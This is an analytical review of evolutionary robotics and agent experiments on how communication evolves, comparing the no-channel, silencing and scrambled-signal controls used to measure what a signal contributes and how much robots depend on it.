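The design partly explains this. Under colony selection among strangers, a colony's score averages ten different genomes. Poor foragers become parents if their colony does well, while good foragers in poor colonies are passed over, so selection only weakly favours good genomes. With clones, the colony average is ten measurements of the same genome, so luck with starting positions largely cancels out. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared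 the same four combinations on another simulated foraging task and found that the best one depends on how much cooperation the task requires.

Ranking the conditions by performance with lights would mix the value of signalling with the efficiency of selection. Clones selected as colonies would have ranked first even if no robot had ever lit up. The percentages are fairer because each compares a condition with its own control, but they still do not show which condition most favours signalling. The 7.1% gain among strangers selected as colonies starts from the lowest baseline. It may be small because strangers' interests agree less well than clones' do, or because weak selection is slow to produce signalling, as it is to produce good foraging. Comparison with the control cannot show which of these explanations is right.

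The relatedness experiment partly resolves this difficulty. Relatedness did not affect the performance of its blind robots, which all evolved under individual selection. In the 2007 controls, clones and strangers selected as individuals also scored alike. Under individual selection, then, the effect of relatedness does come from the lights. Under colony selection, the 2007 baselines were unequal, so it remains unclear whether the effect comes from the lights.

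Disabling the lights prevents communication, but it also leaves fewer weights to evolve. If no robot emits blue light, the four blue inputs stay at zero and the output that controls the light has no effect. Only 12 of the 30 weights then influence behaviour, namely those that link the food, poison and four red inputs to the two tracks. Populations with lights have to evolve good values for all 30 and keep them despite mutation. This larger task may explain some of the loss among strangers selected as individuals, which would fit Mitri's finding that a few robots with extreme reactions to blue light did very badly. A control with working lights that carry no information, such as lights that flash at random in a place unrelated to the robots, would help to separate the effect of the larger task from any harm done by rivals' signals.

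Even where the lights helped, the control does not show how much of the gain came from evolved signals. The experiment with random lights showed that robots benefit from following blue light even when it has not evolved as a signal, because the crowd at the food is bright. Some of the gain among clones could have come from this cue, which marks the food when feeding robots hide its red glow. Randomly flashing lights would be the right baseline here too, but the researchers tested them only with unrelated robots selected as individuals, where signalling did not help.

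Floreano and colleagues did not report what happened when they switched off the lights in finished colonies, so we don't know how much their robots depended on them. This matters most for the colonies that signalled at poison. Their lights appear to have added nothing, but the robots had steered by blue light for hundreds of generations and might have performed much worse without it. Wischmann and colleagues measured dependence by blocking signals in every generation, but they evolved no populations without lights for comparison. The nine two-signal populations depended on the secondary colour, although the 11 populations that had never relied on it performed better.

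## A sender and a receiver on a ring: communication outside the channel provided

Floreano and colleagues knew to look for signals in their foraging robots' lamps. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2023) later gave evolving agents a similar output, but the agents communicated by other means. Displaced communication is communication about something that is not present, as when a honeybee's waggle dance inside the hive indicates where flowers are.

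The agents moved along a circle. A nest took up a quarter of it, and opposite the nest lay five adjacent foraging sites, each an eighth of the circle long. In each trial, one site contained food. A sender and a receiver started together in the middle of the nest, and each could sense its own position on the circle. The sender had a sensor that switched on when it stood on the site with food. The receiver lacked this sensor, so it could not recognise food even when standing on it.

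The sender also produced a signal whose amplitude could take any value from 0 to 1. The receiver perceived it only while both agents were in the nest, and otherwise its signal input was zero. A trial lasted 100 time steps, and an agent at top speed needed 18 to circle the ring. Each pair had five trials, with the food at each site once. The pair's score was the share of time the receiver spent on food during the last 20 steps of each trial, averaged over the five trials. The sender shared this score and got no credit for finding food itself, so neither agent could gain by misleading the other.

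Each agent's controller was a small neural network with five internal neurons that fed back into one another. This feedback gave it the memory a receiver needs to act on a signal after leaving the nest. Bernard and colleagues evolved 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations, about five billion trials.

### What a receiver can score without information

In the no-channel control, the receiver's signal input was zero throughout evolution, and scores levelled off near 0.2. Of the receivers, 67% went to the same site in every trial and were right in one trial out of five. The other 33% moved slowly through all five sites and spent about a fifth of the scored time on each.

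No other strategy could have done better. Without a signal, nothing that the receiver senses differs between the five trials, so it makes the same journey every time. Suppose that it spends *t*₁ to *t*₅ of the last 20 steps on the five sites. Each site has food in exactly one trial, and each step on food is worth 0.01, so the total score is

0.01 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅) ≤ 0.01 × 20 = 0.2

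Any route that keeps the receiver on the sites for all 20 steps earns 0.2, whether the receiver waits at one site or visits them all.

The populations that could communicate scored 0.472 on average, so the channel contributed about 0.27. In these populations, 68% of receivers found the food in at least two of the five trials. A receiver that always knew the right site could score close to 1, since the sender has time to inspect every site and return well before scoring starts. Knowing the right site could therefore add about 0.8 to the score, and the evolved pairs gained roughly a third of that.

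Information is unusually valuable on the ring because the receiver cannot search on its own. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, points out that the design selects pairs, whereas selection in honeybees acts on colonies, and that the design also leaves out the geometry of the dance. In Chrupała's own model, colonies of bee-like agents can find food by random search or by following a dance that points at it. Dancing evolved readily when food was moderately hard to find, but not when food was so abundant that the agents found it anyway, or so sparse that few foragers had a food location to communicate.

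### Which feature carried the information

Bernard and colleagues expected senders to indicate the site by amplitude, for example with a weak signal for one site and a strong one for another, but at the end of evolution the amplitude differed between trials by only 0.005 on average. To check whether receivers used this small difference, the researchers replaced the amplitude at each time step with its average over the five trials. The amplitude then carried no information about the food, but the signal still came at the usual times. The score was 0.471, compared with 0.472 without the change, and the difference was not statistically significant.

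The signal's onset and duration could also differ between trials. The onset was the delay before the receiver first perceived a signal, which depended on when the sender returned to the nest. The duration was the time the two agents spent in the nest together. Both resulted from how the sender moved, as it had no output for either.

The researchers altered these features one at a time in the finished agents. To test onset, they made the receiver perceive the signal earlier or later than the sender emitted it, by the average difference in onset between trials. Scores fell significantly in 38 of the 40 populations. To test duration, they forced senders to stay in the nest once they had entered it, and scores fell in 21 populations. In 20 populations, both changes lowered scores, so 18 relied on onset alone and one on duration alone.

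Neither change significantly harmed the one remaining population, although it too had come to score above 0.2. Its losses may have been too small to detect, or its receivers may have been able to work out the site from either feature, so that altering one left them the other. Tests that alter a single feature can miss such a code.

The onset test has the opposite bias. A receiver that goes to one site after a short delay and to the next after a longer one will go to the wrong site when the researchers shift the delay. If it then scores less than the 0.2 it could earn by ignoring the sender, the size of the loss overstates what the signal was worth. Counting the populations that lost performance, as Bernard and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

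### How an arrival time became a signal

The sender's arrival time was at first a cue. Its food sensor fed into the same network that drove its movement, so a sender with random weights would tend to move differently after touching food. When it returned then depended on where the food was, and Bernard and colleagues suggest that senders came back earlier when the food was close to the nest.

For each population, they identified the first generation in which onset varied with the food site and the first in which the average score was significantly above 0.2. The second followed the first by 1.4 generations on average (plus or minus 2.1), and the two were strongly correlated across the 40 populations (0.90). This order was expected, since no receiver can beat 0.2 until something it perceives varies with the food, but the delay was strikingly short. Receivers with varied wiring were already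 reacting differently to early and late signals, and some of these reactions happened to be useful as soon as the timing became informative.

From then on, selection could also act on the timing. A sender's score came entirely from its receiver, so a change in the sender's movements could spread by selection only if it helped receivers find the food. The arrival time thus became a signal by the historical definition, although it had begun as an accident of wiring.

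### The better code that evolved more slowly

Bernard and colleagues then tested whether amplitude codes could evolve at all. They evolved 40 new populations in which the sender always moved at the same speed in the same direction, so its arrival and time in the nest no longer depended on the food. Amplitude codes evolved in all 40. The amplitude now differed between trials by 0.185 on average, and the final score was 0.510, significantly better than the 0.472 of the populations that used timing.

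These codes took much longer to appear. The average score of the new populations stayed at 0.2 for almost 800 generations, and they took 42 times as long as the others to rise above it. The wait ranged from 20 to 5,000 generations. Amplitude codes face the deadlock described earlier, which timing codes avoided because the sender's movements already varied with the food.

None of the populations that used timing switched to amplitude in 25,000 generations. The researchers attribute this to a fitness valley like the one that trapped the colonies signalling at poison. They add that a second code might evolve alongside the first if the two did not interfere, but this did not happen either.

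The higher score may not be due to amplitude alone. A sender that moves steadily round the ring passes every site and returns to the nest on every lap, whereas the other senders had to evolve a way to search and return. The constraint therefore removed one code and also gave the sender a reliable patrol, and comparing the scores of 0.510 and 0.472 cannot separate the two effects.

### What each test would have shown alone

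| What the researchers changed | When | What the receiver could still use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Amplitude, onset and duration | 0.472 |
| Signal input held at zero | Throughout evolution | Nothing | About 0.2 |
| Amplitude averaged over trials | Finished agents | Onset and duration | 0.471 |
| Onset shifted | Finished agents | Amplitude and duration | Lower in 38 of 40 populations |
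| Sender kept in the nest | Finished agents | Amplitude and onset | Lower in 21 of 40 populations |
| Sender's speed and direction fixed | Throughout evolution | Amplitude | 0.510 |

If the researchers had tested only amplitude as the signal, they would have found almost no relation between amplitude and food, which looks like an absence of positive signalling. Fixing the amplitude lowered the score by 0.001, which looks like an absence of dependence. Both findings are correct for amplitude, but more than half of the pairs' score came from communication.

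The no-channel control avoids this weakness because holding the receiver's input at zero removes amplitude, onset and duration together. It therefore measures the channel's contribution even if nobody knows what the code is. Silencing finished agents in the same way would also have removed all three. Tests of single features are needed to find out how the agents communicate, but unless they cover every feature the receiver can perceive, they cannot support the conclusion that the agents do not communicate.

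### Altering one feature of a richer signal

An earlier experiment applied tests of this kind to signals that agents sent through the intended output. In *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, Marocco and Nolfi evolved teams of four identical simulated robots in an arena with two circular target areas. A team scored best with two robots in each area and lost points for each extra robot in an area. Each robot continuously emitted a value between 0 and 1, which others could detect up to a metre away.

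In the best team whose controllers had a memory, a robot alone in a target area emitted a steady value of about 0.85, and others approached it. When a second robot arrived, the two affected each other's output, and both outputs began to oscillate around 0.57. Robots outside then kept away, and if a third robot got in, one of the three usually left.

Marocco and Nolfi tested whether the oscillation itself affected the other robots or only the signal's average value did. They forced robots in an area with two or more occupants to emit a steady value, and the team did worse with each of the ten values they tried, from 0.1 to 1.0. Below 0.7, robots left areas that held only two robots. At 0.7 and above, the signal largely failed to keep a third robot out or to make one leave.

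A robot that heard the call from a target area dropped its own output almost to zero as it approached. In a second test, with two robots and one target area, Marocco and Nolfi prevented this drop. The share of trials in which both robots reached the area fell from 97.2% to 23.8%, and from 80.9% to 22.5% in robots without memory. The robot in the area probably responded to the newcomer's continuing signal as though the newcomer were already inside, and so stopped calling it in. An analysis of strong emissions alone would have missed that going quiet was part of the code.

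The same study used both a no-channel control and silencing. Teams that evolved with signals did better than teams that evolved without them and teams that were silenced. The latter two scored about the same, so contribution and dependence were nearly equal. Marocco and Nolfi explain that a robot was often out of range of the others during evolution, so selection also favoured robots that could manage alone. A receiver on the ring, by contrast, could not manage alone.

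### Agents without a signalling channel

Quinn made the case for looking beyond the designed channel before either experiment, in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (2001). Quinn criticised the models of the time for giving agents emissions that did nothing except signal and sensors that detected nothing except signals. Because neither the emission nor the response could be useful for any other reason, these models ruled out the ritualization of a cue and could not explain how either came to exist before communication did.

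Part of this criticism applies to the ring, where the sender's amplitude had no use except as a signal. The sender's movements had no other use either, since it earned nothing by visiting food. The experiment shows a signal arising from accidental movement, but does not show whether one can arise from behaviour that already serves a purpose.

Quinn's agents were simulated wheeled robots, each with eight infrared sensors that detected objects up to about five centimetres away. Two robots started near each other and had ten seconds to move 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing contact. The robots were cylindrical, so neither could sense which way the other was facing, and a robot that simply drove off usually lost the other. One had to lead and the other to follow, but both had the same kind of controller and nothing assigned the roles.

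In 27 of 30 runs, the robots evolved a solution. Quinn analysed one in detail. Both robots turned anticlockwise until they faced each other. The one that finished first moved close to its partner and rocked back and forth. When the partner finished turning, it reversed away and the first robot followed.

Quinn traced this exchange through the neural network and found that it depended on two sensors. As a robot turned, its front left sensor normally detected the partner first. If the partner was so close that this sensor stayed at or near its maximum for three time steps in a row, the robot reversed and became the leader. Otherwise it kept turning until a sensor at the front detected the partner, then moved forward. This brought it close to the partner, which was the signal that made the partner lead.

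The evolutionary record shows where the parts came from:

- From about generation 20 to 50, the robots simply drove straight ahead.
- Over the next 50 generations, they evolved to stop or turn to avoid collisions. Two robots that met head-on now got stuck, edging towards each other and backing off.
- By generation 110, some robots reversed when another stayed close for long enough. This broke the deadlock, because the other robot resumed its forward drive and so followed.
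- Until about generation 370, the population contained both robots that reversed and robots that did not. Robots also evolved to turn on the spot when they sensed nothing, which made such meetings more likely.

The behaviour took another thousand generations to reach its final form. The robots had first stayed close to each other as a result of avoiding collisions, and reversing was useful only because the partner already tended to drive forward.

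Ten years later, Arranz, Noble and Silverman, in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the task with different sensors and with simple if-then rules in place of neural networks. Very similar behaviour evolved, which suggests that Quinn's result did not depend on the details of the robots. But they doubted that the behaviour was communication. In their example, one person drives round the block until a friend sees the car and comes out. The two are coordinated, but the driver sends no signal. Honking three times would be a signal, because its only purpose would be to inform the friend.

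Arranz and colleagues looked for a movement that had become exaggerated over generations, as a ritualized signal should, but mostly found that the strategy stayed the same once it had appeared. They then added noise to the sensors, which might favour clearer signals, and gave some robots one or two bits of memory. Memory improved performance and noise reduced it. In some runs with memory, the rocking movement grew from one step each way to two, but these were not the best runs, and there was no general trend. They called the behaviour at best a borderline case of signalling.

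Requiring exaggeration is stricter than the historical definition, which requires only that selection shaped the behaviour because of its effect on the receiver. Quinn reports that, once some robots reversed when approached, others evolved ways of triggering that response more often. That would make the approach a signal in Quinn's run. The evidence is weaker in the runs of Arranz and colleagues, where the strategy hardly changed. Two teams that behave alike at the end of evolution may therefore differ in whether they signal, and only the record of their evolution can show this.

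The robots in both studies had nothing to tell each other about the world beyond their own positions. Fox and Bullock (2022), in *Nectar of the Bots*, review later work in which agents had more to communicate. In 2008, Williams and colleagues put a sender and a receiver on a ring. The agents had no signal output, but they could sense each other when close. At first the sender pushed and pulled the receiver to the target or waited beside the target. When the researchers confined the sender to a quarter of the ring, it evolved a different movement for each of four target locations.

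Campos and Froese (2017) simplified the agents further, so that each could sense only whether the other was within a certain distance. The sender came to indicate the target's location by how long the two stayed in contact. In one of the best solutions from Fox and Bullock's repeat of this experiment, the sender turned back at a time that depended on the target's location, and this changed when the two agents regained contact. The target lay between 0.5 and 1 on a line, and the receiver finished within 0.05 of it in 99.2% of trials. Timing carried location here too, but these agents had no signal whose amplitude they could have used instead.

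The scores of the two experiments are not comparable. In Fox and Bullock's task, a receiver that ignored the sender and went to the average target location had a fitness of 0.816, so a score of 0.8 is not evidence of communication. On the ring of Bernard and colleagues, any score above 0.2 is evidence of communication.

Agents that learn during their lives can also communicate by movement, which complicates the no-channel control. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairs of neural-network agents to pick up the more valuable of two items together. Each agent saw the value of only one item. By default, the agents could exchange messages but not see each other, and they succeeded in 85% of test episodes. Agents trained without messages succeeded in 60% of episodes if they could see each other and 40% if they could not.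 Among the agents without messages, completed episodes lasted about six steps for those that could see each other and five for those that could not. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues interpret the extra step as time spent on informative movement.

Messages therefore added 45 percentage points to the score of agents that had no other way to inform each other. Agents that could see each other came within 25 points of the same score when trained without any messages. A control that removes only the message channel measures what messages add to whatever else the agents can perceive of one another.

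## Two robots and a one-bit signal: communication when the information is needed

How much a channel adds to a team depends on what the agents can find out without it. Montes-Gonzalez tested this with the two-robot team described earlier, telling some robots where the food was and leaving others to find it. The robots that had to find the food solved the task in three ways, only one of which used a signal that meant "food".

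### The robots and their signal

The robots are simulated copies of the e-puck, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. Each is 7.4 centimetres across and moves at up to 12.6 centimetres per second. The arena is a square with one-metre sides, and the food is a dark disc 20 centimetres wide whose position changes every episode. Sensors on a robot's underside detect the disc only when the robot is on top of it, and its other sensors detect walls and the partner only within seven centimetres. A robot therefore has to search blindly. Even if it never crossed its own path, it would need about 40 seconds of a 60-second episode to sweep the whole floor.

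Fifteen times a second, each robot either emits a signal or stays silent, so the signal is a single bit with no further content. The partner can perceive the signal's direction and strength at any distance, but not what the sender is doing. The direction indicates where food is if robots emit only at food, but only where the sender is if they emit everywhere.

Both robots run the same network, and selection acts on the team's score. The robots differ in the starting values of two inputs, called fear and hunger, which change by fixed rules during the episode. In Floreano and colleagues' experiment, clones selected as colonies signalled reliably. Montes-Gonzalez chose the same arrangement so that only the value of the information would vary.

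The network that scores best over six episodes probably owes its score to luck as well as skill. Montes-Gonzalez therefore retested the best networks of the last ten generations in 12 fresh episodes, and the winner became the run's champion. Each champion then ran through 100 new episodes three times, once with the signal normal, once with it off, and once with its direction scrambled. The starting positions were the same each time, so differences in the results come from the signal.

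### Told where the food is

In the compass condition, the network had two more inputs, for the direction of the food and how near it was. The population reached a fitness of 0.9 in fewer than 40 generations, and the champion scored 0.928. Its robots drove almost straight to the food in every episode and never left it. The champion's score means each robot spent only about four seconds off the food, roughly the time it takes to get there.

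These robots also stopped signalling. Emission across the population fell below 1.5% by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90, and the champion scored 0.928 in all three versions of the test. The loss of signalling is somewhat surprising, because emitting carried no penalty and a useless signal could have persisted. Perhaps signals disturbed the partner's steering by changing its inputs, or a silent lineage spread for some unrelated reason.

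Montes-Gonzalez ran the compass condition only once, and two of the six comparable runs without a compass also ended in silence. The silence alone is therefore weak evidence that the compass caused it. The score is better evidence, because a signal could have raised it by at most 0.072, and most of that gap came from unavoidable travel time.

If robots already know where the food is, an experimenter who wants them to communicate may have to reward them for doing so, as Montes-Gonzalez (2026) did in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*.

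Agents that learn show a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (2026), the experimenters removed messages from trained agents without retraining them. On reasoning problems, where a listener could see a speaker's solution only through a hint, accuracy fell by about 5 to 13 percentage points when listeners got no hint and no chance to revise. In grid games where each agent could see everything it needed for its decision, removing messages made no clear difference. In one pursuit game, agents made 1.12 captures per episode with instructions from others and 1.16 without messages.

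### Three teams with nearly the same score

Without a compass, three runs in the small arena produced champions whose scores did not differ significantly, although they used the signal very differently.

| Run | Strategy | Normal | Signal off | Random direction | Emits on food | Emits off food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Referential signal | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | No signal | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
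| 3 | Beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 | 82.5% | 99.8% |

The first team used the signal to mean "I am on the food". About 99% of its signals came from there, so a robot that drove towards a signal was almost always heading for the food. The second team never signalled, and each robot searched alone. The third team signalled almost all the time and interrupted the signal only on the food.

The compass shows how much better all three could have done. A robot searching alone did about 0.35 better when it knew the food's position from the start. A signal cannot help that much, because one robot has to find the food before it can tell the other.

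### Good searchers and good sharers

A simple model of search explains how a team with a useful signal can tie with a team that has none. Suppose that a robot on its own has the same chance of reaching the food in every second, takes τ seconds on average, and stays once it arrives. In an episode of *T* seconds, its average time off the food is

τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

With the signal off, the first team's robots spent 54% of the episode, or 32.4 seconds, off the food, which gives a τ of about 43 seconds. The silent team's robots spent 25.6 seconds off the food, which gives a τ of about 29 seconds. The silent team was therefore much better at searching.

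The signalling team made up for this by sharing what it found. When two robots search independently, the first finds the food in 21.5 seconds on average here, half the time one robot would take alone. If the other then drives straight over, as the compass robots did, the team should score about 0.63. The signalling team scored 0.588. The model also predicts that both robots would reach the food in 57% of episodes with the signal off. Montes-Gonzalez observed 53%, compared with 86% with the signal on.

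By the same arithmetic, a team that searched as well as the silent one and also shared its finds would score about 0.72, which neither run reached. A signal that spares the second robot most of its searching weakens selection for searching well, and a team that already searches well gains less from its first crude signals. Either effect could have kept the runs from combining good searching with signalling, but one run of each kind is not enough to tell whether it did.

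### Why a false direction can be worse than silence

Random directions hurt the first team more than silence did, because its robots followed them even when they were wrong, instead of continuing to search as they do when they hear nothing.

False directions hardly affect the first robot to arrive, since the robots send almost no signals before one of them reaches the food. The model suggests that the team would score about 0.33 if the second robot never arrived, which is close to its actual score of 0.353. False directions therefore seem to have kept the second robot away for nearly the whole episode.

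Twenty years earlier, Tuci, Ampatzis and colleagues (2006), in *Operational Aspects of the Evolved Signalling Behaviour*, had distorted direction by varying amounts. Their three robots had to reach a light without hitting the walls or each other. Two could detect walls but not the light, and the third could detect the light but not walls, so they had to travel together. They kept in contact by sound, rotating as they moved so that the loudness at each robot's two microphones rose and fell with the position of the others.

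Ten seconds into each trial, the researchers began altering what one type of robot heard, as if the robots emitting the sound had turned by a fixed angle between 18 and 180 degrees. The larger the angle, the more trials failed, mostly because robots hit walls after losing contact with each other. Altering the apparent distance of the sound generally did less harm. Testing several levels of distortion let the researchers see how the harm grew, which a single random condition cannot show.

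Biologists also scramble the direction information in honeybee dances. A dancing bee uses gravity as the reference for the angle of its dance. Turning the hive on its side removes that reference, so the bees dance in inconsistent directions and their recruits no longer go to a particular place. According to *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use*, a directional light restores the reference, so the same colony can be compared with and without direction information.

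Many such experiments found no benefit from the directional information. Schürch and Grüter (2014), in *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs*, suggest a reason. Experimenters often switched a colony back and forth between oriented and disoriented dances, but a recruited bee may keep visiting a good source for days. Some of the benefit of the oriented dances would then appear in the disoriented periods. In Schürch and Grüter's simulations, the information helped colonies in almost all the conditions they tried. The e-puck test avoids this problem because the food moves between episodes, so earlier finds are of no use.

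### A beacon that the team could not do without

When the signal was switched off, the third team's score fell by 83%, from 0.600 to 0.103. The first team lost far less. The third team's loss overstates what its signal contributed, because even with the signal on, this beacon team scored only 0.026 higher than the team that never signalled, well within the variation between episodes. Judged by the loss alone, the beacon would seem almost four times as valuable as the referential signal.

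The collapse measures dependence on the signal, and the difference between the two teams' evolutionary histories explains its size. In the first team, a searching robot normally heard nothing until its partner found the food, so switching the signal off put it in a situation it had met in every episode of its evolution. In the beacon team, a searching robot heard its partner nearly all the time, with only short gaps of silence.

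Those gaps were also informative. The robots signalled in 99.8% of the steps they spent off the food and in 82.5% of the steps on it, so about 99% of all silent steps came from a robot on the food. A partner could in principle have taken a pause as a sign of food. The three tests cannot show whether it did, because switching the signal off removes both the direction and the pauses, while the random version scrambles the direction but keeps the pauses.

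Direction mattered, since the score was only 0.203 in the random version, where the signals came at the right times from the wrong places. But this was still about twice the score with the signal off, the reverse of the first team's result. This was probably because the beacon team's network needed the input to be active to drive normally, even when its direction was false.

### A larger arena

Montes-Gonzalez then made the search harder by enlarging the arena to 1.5 metres a side. The floor was 2.25 times as large, but the food was the same size and episodes lasted only 1.5 times as long. Montes-Gonzalez first moved the champions from the small arena into the large one without further evolution. The compass team's score did not fall, while the referential team lost 5% of its score, the beacon team 23% and the silent team 36%. Noise in the motors or sensors had much less effect, under 15%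 in every run.

The second test consisted of three new runs in which the robots evolved in the large arena from the start. One team evolved a referential signal and scored 0.551, one never signalled and scored 0.387, and one evolved a beacon and scored 0.229. The referential team's lead of 0.165 over the team that never signalled corresponds to about 15 more seconds on the food for each robot.

The silent teams stand in for a no-channel control, so the gap between a signalling team and the silent team from the same arena is a rough estimate of how much the signal contributes.

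| Arena | Strategy | Score | Lead over the silent team | Loss when silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Referential signal | 0.588 | +0.014 | 0.128 |
| 1 m | Beacon | 0.600 | +0.026 | 0.497 |
| 1.5 m | Referential signal | 0.551 | +0.164 | 0.173 |
| 1.5 m | Beacon | 0.229 | −0.158 | 0.147 |

For the referential signal in the large arena, the two measures nearly agree. The signalling team scored 0.378 when silenced and the silent team scored 0.387, so the two searched about equally well and the signal accounts for the signalling team's higher score. This is consistent with the search model, which predicts 0.54 for robots that search at the silenced team's rate and share their finds. In the small arena, the signalling team was the worse searcher, so silencing it overstated the signal's contribution.

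The large-arena beacon shows that dependence can be positive when the contribution is negative. That team lost almost two thirds of its score when silenced, although even with its signal it scored much lower than a team with no signal. When a robot follows a partner that has not found the food, both end up in the same part of the floor, which wastes much of the search in a large arena.

Montes-Gonzalez concludes that the strategies rank in the same order in both tests, with the beacon last, but the reported losses do not support this. The small-arena beacon champion lost 23% in the large arena, which leaves it with about 0.46, and the silent champion lost 36%, which leaves it with about 0.37. The small-arena beacon also did about twice as well in the large arena as the beacon that evolved there, so that beacon's score of 0.229 may reflect one poor run more than a weakness of beacons in general.

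Montes-Gonzalez expected the harder task to make communication more common, but the robots communicated in two of three runs in each arena. The study attributes the lack of communication in the other runs to the deadlock described earlier.

### How much three runs can show

With three runs per condition, these frequencies are very uncertain. If communication evolves in two of three runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 99%. Pooling the two arenas gives four of six runs, which only narrows the range to between 22% and 96%. Only a very large effect of arena size on how often signals evolve would be detectable. The 2007 experiment on foraging colonies had 20 runs per condition, and even there a 12 to 8 split between two kinds of signal was due to chance.

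The significance tests need care for the same reason. Montes-Gonzalez compared champions over 100 matched episodes and reports a probability of 0.0003 that the large-arena gap between the referential and silent teams arose by chance. That probability applies only to those two champions. The study evolved only one team of each kind in that arena, so the test doesn't measure how often a team with a referential signal would beat a team without one.

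The silent team is also a biased substitute for a control. A run may end in silence because its robots happened to become good searchers early on, so a signal could add little. Teams that evolved without a channel would include poor searchers as well as good ones, so they might score lower on average than the silent teams. If so, the signals contributed more than the leads in the table suggest.

### Reflexes that interfere

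The same study tested whether built-in reflexes would help the robots evolve communication. Here the network competed with two fixed behaviours, exploring and avoiding obstacles, for control of the wheels. A mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help vertebrates select actions, chose between them. When the behaviours' priorities evolved along with the network, three runs scored 0.362, 0.356 and 0.369, far below the average of 0.587 for networks alone.

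The avoidance reflex made a robot avoid its partner as an obstacle when the two should have fed side by side. But in the version whose priorities Montes-Gonzalez set by hand, robots left the food 46 times, and only 5 of those departures followed an avoidance reflex. More harm seems to have come from the fixed behaviours taking over for about a third of the time, mostly while the robots were searching. When the priorities could evolve, evolution weakened the avoidance reflex in all three runs.

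The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale. One of the three runs evolved a referential signal, and its score fell by 0.062 when the signal was silenced. With the signal working, it scored only 0.006 more than a run that never signalled.

In the version with hand-set priorities, the robots emitted in 97.1% of their steps on food and 16.4% of their steps elsewhere, so there was positive signalling. There was also positive listening, since random directions lowered the score from 0.257 to 0.195. Yet the team did as well without the channel, scoring 0.268 with the signal switched off. The robots spent so little time on food that about a third of their signals came from elsewhere, and following the signals apparently gained nothing overall.

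### A benefit that the task did not require

Signals had already evolved without being rewarded, in a task where no robot strictly needed them. In *Evolution of Signaling in a Multi-Robot System* (Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues, 2008), groups of robots had to tell two environments apart. In one, a band on the floor around a light had an opening that let the robots through. In the other, the band had no opening, and the robots had to move away from the light. A robot could discover that there was no opening only by circling the band for a while without finding one, so it had to accumulate evidence over time.

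The fitness function did not reward signalling, but some groups evolved a sound signal. In *Evolution of Signalling in a Multi-Robot System*, the supporting material for that article, Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2006) traced how the network produced the sound in one group. The sound output rose as a robot circled, and it passed a threshold when the robot determined that there was no opening. The robot left the band, and so did a robot that heard the sound.

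Communication made the groups' decisions faster and more robust, which Ampatzis and colleagues call a "hidden" benefit. Each robot's evidence was noisy, so two robots would seldom reach the threshold at the same moment. When the first to decide alerts the other, the pair doesn't have to wait for the slower robot. This also makes a false alarm more harmful, because one mistaken robot can take its partner away from an open band. The benefit carried over when the researchers loaded the evolved controllers into real robots.

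In a later chapter on the same kind of task, Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2010) note that robots that did not cooperate could in principle have been just as successful. This complicates the idea that communication depends on the value of information. If the best possible solitary robot does as well as the best possible pair, the information has no value by the strict definition. It can still help the robots that evolution produces, which decide slowly or unreliably when alone. The small-arena e-pucks are a similar case, since their signal made up for poor searching that a better network would have avoided.

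Comparing a group that signals with one that does not is more informative when the experimenter plans the comparison in advance. *Self-Organisation and Communication in Groups of Simulated and Physical Robots* made a planned comparison using robots that had to move together while avoiding holes and open edges. It tested one version with no direct communication, one with hand-designed signals and one with fully evolved signals. The version with fully evolved signals was the most efficient.

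Results in the supporting material from Ampatzis and colleagues also show that removing a channel from finished robots can make them fail even when they don't use that channel to decide. To find out what each neuron did, the researchers held its activity at its average value and tested the group in 500 trials in each environment. In the group that signalled, holding the sound input or the sound output at its average stopped the robots from solving the environment without an opening, as expected. But holding the sound input at its average also caused a group that did not use sound to decide to fail in that environment. Its robots still found the opening when there was one, but when there was none they stayed on the band and never moved away.

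## A signal moved to a new simulator: switching it off leaves success unchanged

A signal's usefulness can also change when robots move to a simulator with different physics. In a separate study from the one on one-bit signals, Montes-Gonzalez used two simulated robots, A and B, whose signalling had evolved in a flat, grid-based simulator. The new simulator added friction, inertia and collisions. The robots again had to reach food, this time among obstacles. Each robot had its own network, evolved for its own role.

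### Moving the networks unchanged

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, first moved the networks to the new simulator without further evolution. On the grid, robots had turned on the spot, but in an early version of the new simulator they crept forward as they turned, so a robot trying to get away from a wall slid along it. Even after Montes-Gonzalez corrected this, A came within the required eight centimetres of the food in only 1 of 30 trials, and B in none.

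These scores leave out some near misses. The recorded values imply that A came within nine centimetres in seven more trials. In a further test, Montes-Gonzalez gave B the direction of its partner instead of that of the food during some of the partner's signals. B's closest approach improved in seven trials and worsened slightly in four. In two of the seven, it ended up less than a centimetre short of the threshold, where before it had stayed about 25 and 53 centimetres from the food. B still never arrived, and Montes-Gonzalez concluded that the problem was at least partly navigation, not just the signal.

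### A signal that the designer paid for

In the later study, the robots evolved for another 150 generations in the new simulator. Sixteen times a second, each robot drove forward, drove back, turned left, turned right or signalled. Each robot's network received the direction of the food throughout. Robots with that information stopped signalling in the compass test, but here the fitness function rewarded them for signalling and responding.

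| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Moving towards the food | 150,000 × distance gained |
| Being stuck, per decision | −100 |
| Approaching a signalling partner faster than the food | +20,000 |
| Signalling at the food before the partner arrives, per decision | +750 |
| Not signalling at the food before the partner arrives, per decision | −2,500 |
| Completing the task | 3,000,000, or 900,000 if the robots arrive far apart in time |

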